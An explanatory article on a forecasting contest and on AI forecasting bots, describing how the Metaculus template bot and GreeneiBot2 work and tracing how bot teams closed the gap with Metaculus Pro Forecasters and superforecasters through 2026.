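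The economist Ezra Karger did better by choosing whose forecasts to combine. In the version of the 2023 contest that let people read everyone else's forecasts, he used only those from superforecasters who had given plausible odds on the stock market and Bitcoin. He compared these with Manifold's prices and adjusted the results where he strongly disagreed. Only four of the 4,215 entries across both versions beat his. He had also come seventh the year before, so Alexander suspected that his result was mostly due to skill.

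Wildeford's record is also hard to explain by luck alone. He came 20th of 508 in 2022. In 2023 he came 65th of about 3,300 in the version with a five-minute research limit, and 12th of 460 in the version Karger entered. He was also 14th of 421 in the separate survey about AI progress in 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. If finishing places were random, the chance of doing at least as well in all three of the 2022 contest, the five-minute version and the AI survey would be about 1 in 39,000. That figure exaggerates the case somewhat, because people are more likely to mention a well-known forecaster's good results than his bad ones. Still, he was very probably much better than the typical entrant even before he won. His first place adds little evidence, because a forecaster who regularly finishes in the top 20 can come first in one year without having improved.

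## How well did the forecasting bots do?

Two bots finished near the top of the contest. GreeneiBot2 came 9th of 2,975 entrants, behind eight people, and metac-o1+asknews, from Alexander's contest partner Metaculus, came 11th. When Alexander announced the results, he asked whoever had built the bots to email him so that he could profile them.

Both places are in the top 0.4%. But in the first half of 2025, ten Pro Forecasters beat the best bots by a wide margin in tournaments that Metaculus ran to compare them.

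### How the two bots worked

metac-o1+asknews is one of Metaculus' template bots, simple programs that use the same prompt with different language models so that Metaculus can compare the models. Its name gives its two main parts: o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and AskNews, a news search service. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, published the prompt in their analysis of the first quarter of 2025.

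The program builds a prompt from the question's title, background, resolution criteria and fine print, a summary of recent news from AskNews, and the date. The prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview. The model's instructions are to write four short notes on how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, how the question could resolve No, and how it could resolve Yes, and then to end with a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

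The program runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five probabilities. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so combining several reduces the effect of one unusual answer. Combining them can't correct a bad news summary, because all five runs rely on the same search. The program isn't given the crowd's forecast, so metac-o1 probably didn't reach 11th place by copying it.

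Most of the bot's skill seems to have come from o1. In Metaculus' bot tournament that quarter, metac-o1 came first of 45 bots, while a bot using the same prompt with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, came 44th. Wilson and Bash conclude that the choice of model matters most and that extra prompting and software usually add little. One exception was twsummerbot, which also used GPT-4o but let the model decide which tools to use, and came 8th.

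GreeneiBot2's maker has not released the code but has published an overview, which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* summarises. The bot researches in several ways at once, including through AskNews, Perplexity's research tools and web searches with GPT-5. It also takes screenshots of pages linked in the resolution criteria and has a model read them. It then collects forecasts from language models, checks that they follow the platform's rules and combines several runs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the overview describes a later version than the one that entered the contest in January. Metaculus declines to attribute the bot's success to any part of its design.

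### Ten Pros against ten bots

In the first quarter of 2025, 34 bot makers competed for $30,000 on 424 questions. In the second, 54 competed for the same amount on 348 questions. Each quarter, Metaculus also gave about 100 of the questions to ten Pro Forecasters and hid their answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. According to Metaculus, the Pros had an advantage in the second quarter because they had two days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while each question was open to the bots for only two hours.

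Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, because using the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on them. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and compared the bot team with the Pros.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros give 60% to something that happens and the bots give it 50%, the bots score -18. Their average was similar in early 2025, at -17.7 over 96 shared questions in the first quarter and -20.03 over 93 in the second. Both results are very unlikely to be due to luck.

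All ten Pros also finished ahead of every individual bot in both quarters. The best bot in the first quarter, metac-o1, placed 11th, and it also placed 11th in the ACX contest.

### Why both results can hold

The contest's thousands of entrants were a much weaker standard than ten Pros. Many skipped most of the questions, while a bot can easily answer them all. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone, shows how much this matters. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), one template bot came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It was also 37th among the 51 participants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, well below the middle.

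But skipped questions explain only part of the bots' success in the ACX contest. Even if only 300 entrants answered nearly every question, 9th place would still be in the top 3% of that group.

The contest's format also favored the bots. Nearly all its questions were yes-or-no, while the bots did worst against the Pros on multiple-choice questions. In the first quarter, they scored -37.5 on multiple-choice questions and -9.8 on yes-or-no questions. In the second, they scored -32.9 and -14.8. These averages come from small samples, but the Pros' lead on yes-or-no questions like Alexander's was probably smaller than their overall lead.

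Luck could also affect the results a lot, because the contest had only about 32 questions. Metaculus' Quarterly Cup in early 2025 had 42 questions, and one was about how high the better of two template bots would finish. One of those bots, metac-o1, forecast its own performance much better than the community did. The points from that question moved it from 34th place to 25th out of 617.

Alexander's note also mentions only the two most successful bots. The total number of bots in the contest doesn't seem to be public, but suppose it was 45, as in Metaculus' bot tournament that quarter. If each bot had been equally likely to finish anywhere among the 2,975 entrants, the chance of at least two finishing in the top 11 would have been about 1%. If each had instead been equally likely to finish anywhere in the top tenth, the chance would have been about 50%. The two high finishes are good evidence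 that the bots were better than typical entrants, but not that either was among the best dozen forecasters. Bots that use similar models and news also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes two high finishes even less surprising.

These two had good records elsewhere. GreeneiBot2 was in the top six of Metaculus' bot tournament in late 2024, and it won the spring 2026 tournament against 172 others. Both were probably strong forecasters by the standards of the contest, though the Pros were still clearly better at the time.

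### The gap closes

In his results note, Alexander mentioned work by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that bots would overtake people in late 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. It had extended the trend in models' scores in a straight line and projected that they would reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus similarly projected that its simple template bots would catch up with the Pros around June 2027.

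In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published at Astral Codex Ten on 2 July 2026, Alexander reported meeting one startup founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. He believed both. He also asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know for years whether any of these forecasts is right, and the claims of trading profits came from founders with products to sell.

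Two weeks later the Forecasting Research Institute answered him with better evidence. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system scored below them, but if the two were equally accurate, a shortfall at least that large would appear about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

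The comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how superforecasters would have done on newer questions, because the institute last collected their predictions in 2024. It warns that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench's market scores, also points out that forecasters on the benchmark see the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a system could do well on these questions largely by copying it.

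Metaculus' own tests avoid both problems, because the Pros answer the same new questions as the bots, and the bots can't see their forecasts. The Pros' lead there almost disappeared between 2025 and 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figures:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval | Pros ahead of every bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | -17.7 | -28.3 to -7.0 | 10 of 10 |
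| Second quarter 2025 | -20.03 | -28.63 to -11.41 | 10 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | -4.87 to 2.37 | 9 of 10 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | about -6.5 to 6 (inferred) | 4 of 10 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is tiny. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93.5% of the time. The rough interval in the table is calculated from that figure, and it means either team could really be ahead by several points. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the average was nearly even.

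Only the best bots have caught up. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 bots from the summer tournament, the combined forecast scored -12.08. Combining thousands of people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot in the ACX contests, but adding weak bots to strong ones made the forecasts worse.

### Where Alexander and Metaculus differ

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. He meant specialised systems, but thought that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind and would match top humans by the end of the year.

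Metaculus has been more cautious. In May 2026 it said that the Pros had won every comparison so far, and it distrusted several papers that reported that models had matched superforecasters. Those papers tested models on questions whose answers were already known, so information about the outcome could leak into the model's training or its search results. Metaculus also pointed out that the claims contradicted ForecastBench, where superforecasters were still ahead, though they no longer were in July. In December, Wilson still described the summer result as a win for the Pros, but by too small a margin to confirm that they were better. Metaculus had also warned against treating the spring result as a tie just because the difference was too small to detect.

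Much of the disagreement is about what counts as top human performance. In the Cup, bots compete with individuals and have done very well. The forecaster Robert de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer Cup. He works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

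Metaculus' main comparison is between the bots and the combined forecast of ten Pros, which is harder to beat than most of the Pros individually. The best bot in summer 2026 finished ahead of six of the ten, so Alexander's claim fits that season's individual rankings well. "Equal" is a reasonable description of the two 2026 team results, but "beat" is not, because the bot team has not finished ahead in any of the six comparisons Metaculus has published.

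Alexander limits his claim to traditional questions, which ask only whether something will happen. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Causal questions, such as whether the election result would cause the crash, are even harder to score because nobody can rerun the election. The institute is trying out causal questions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.
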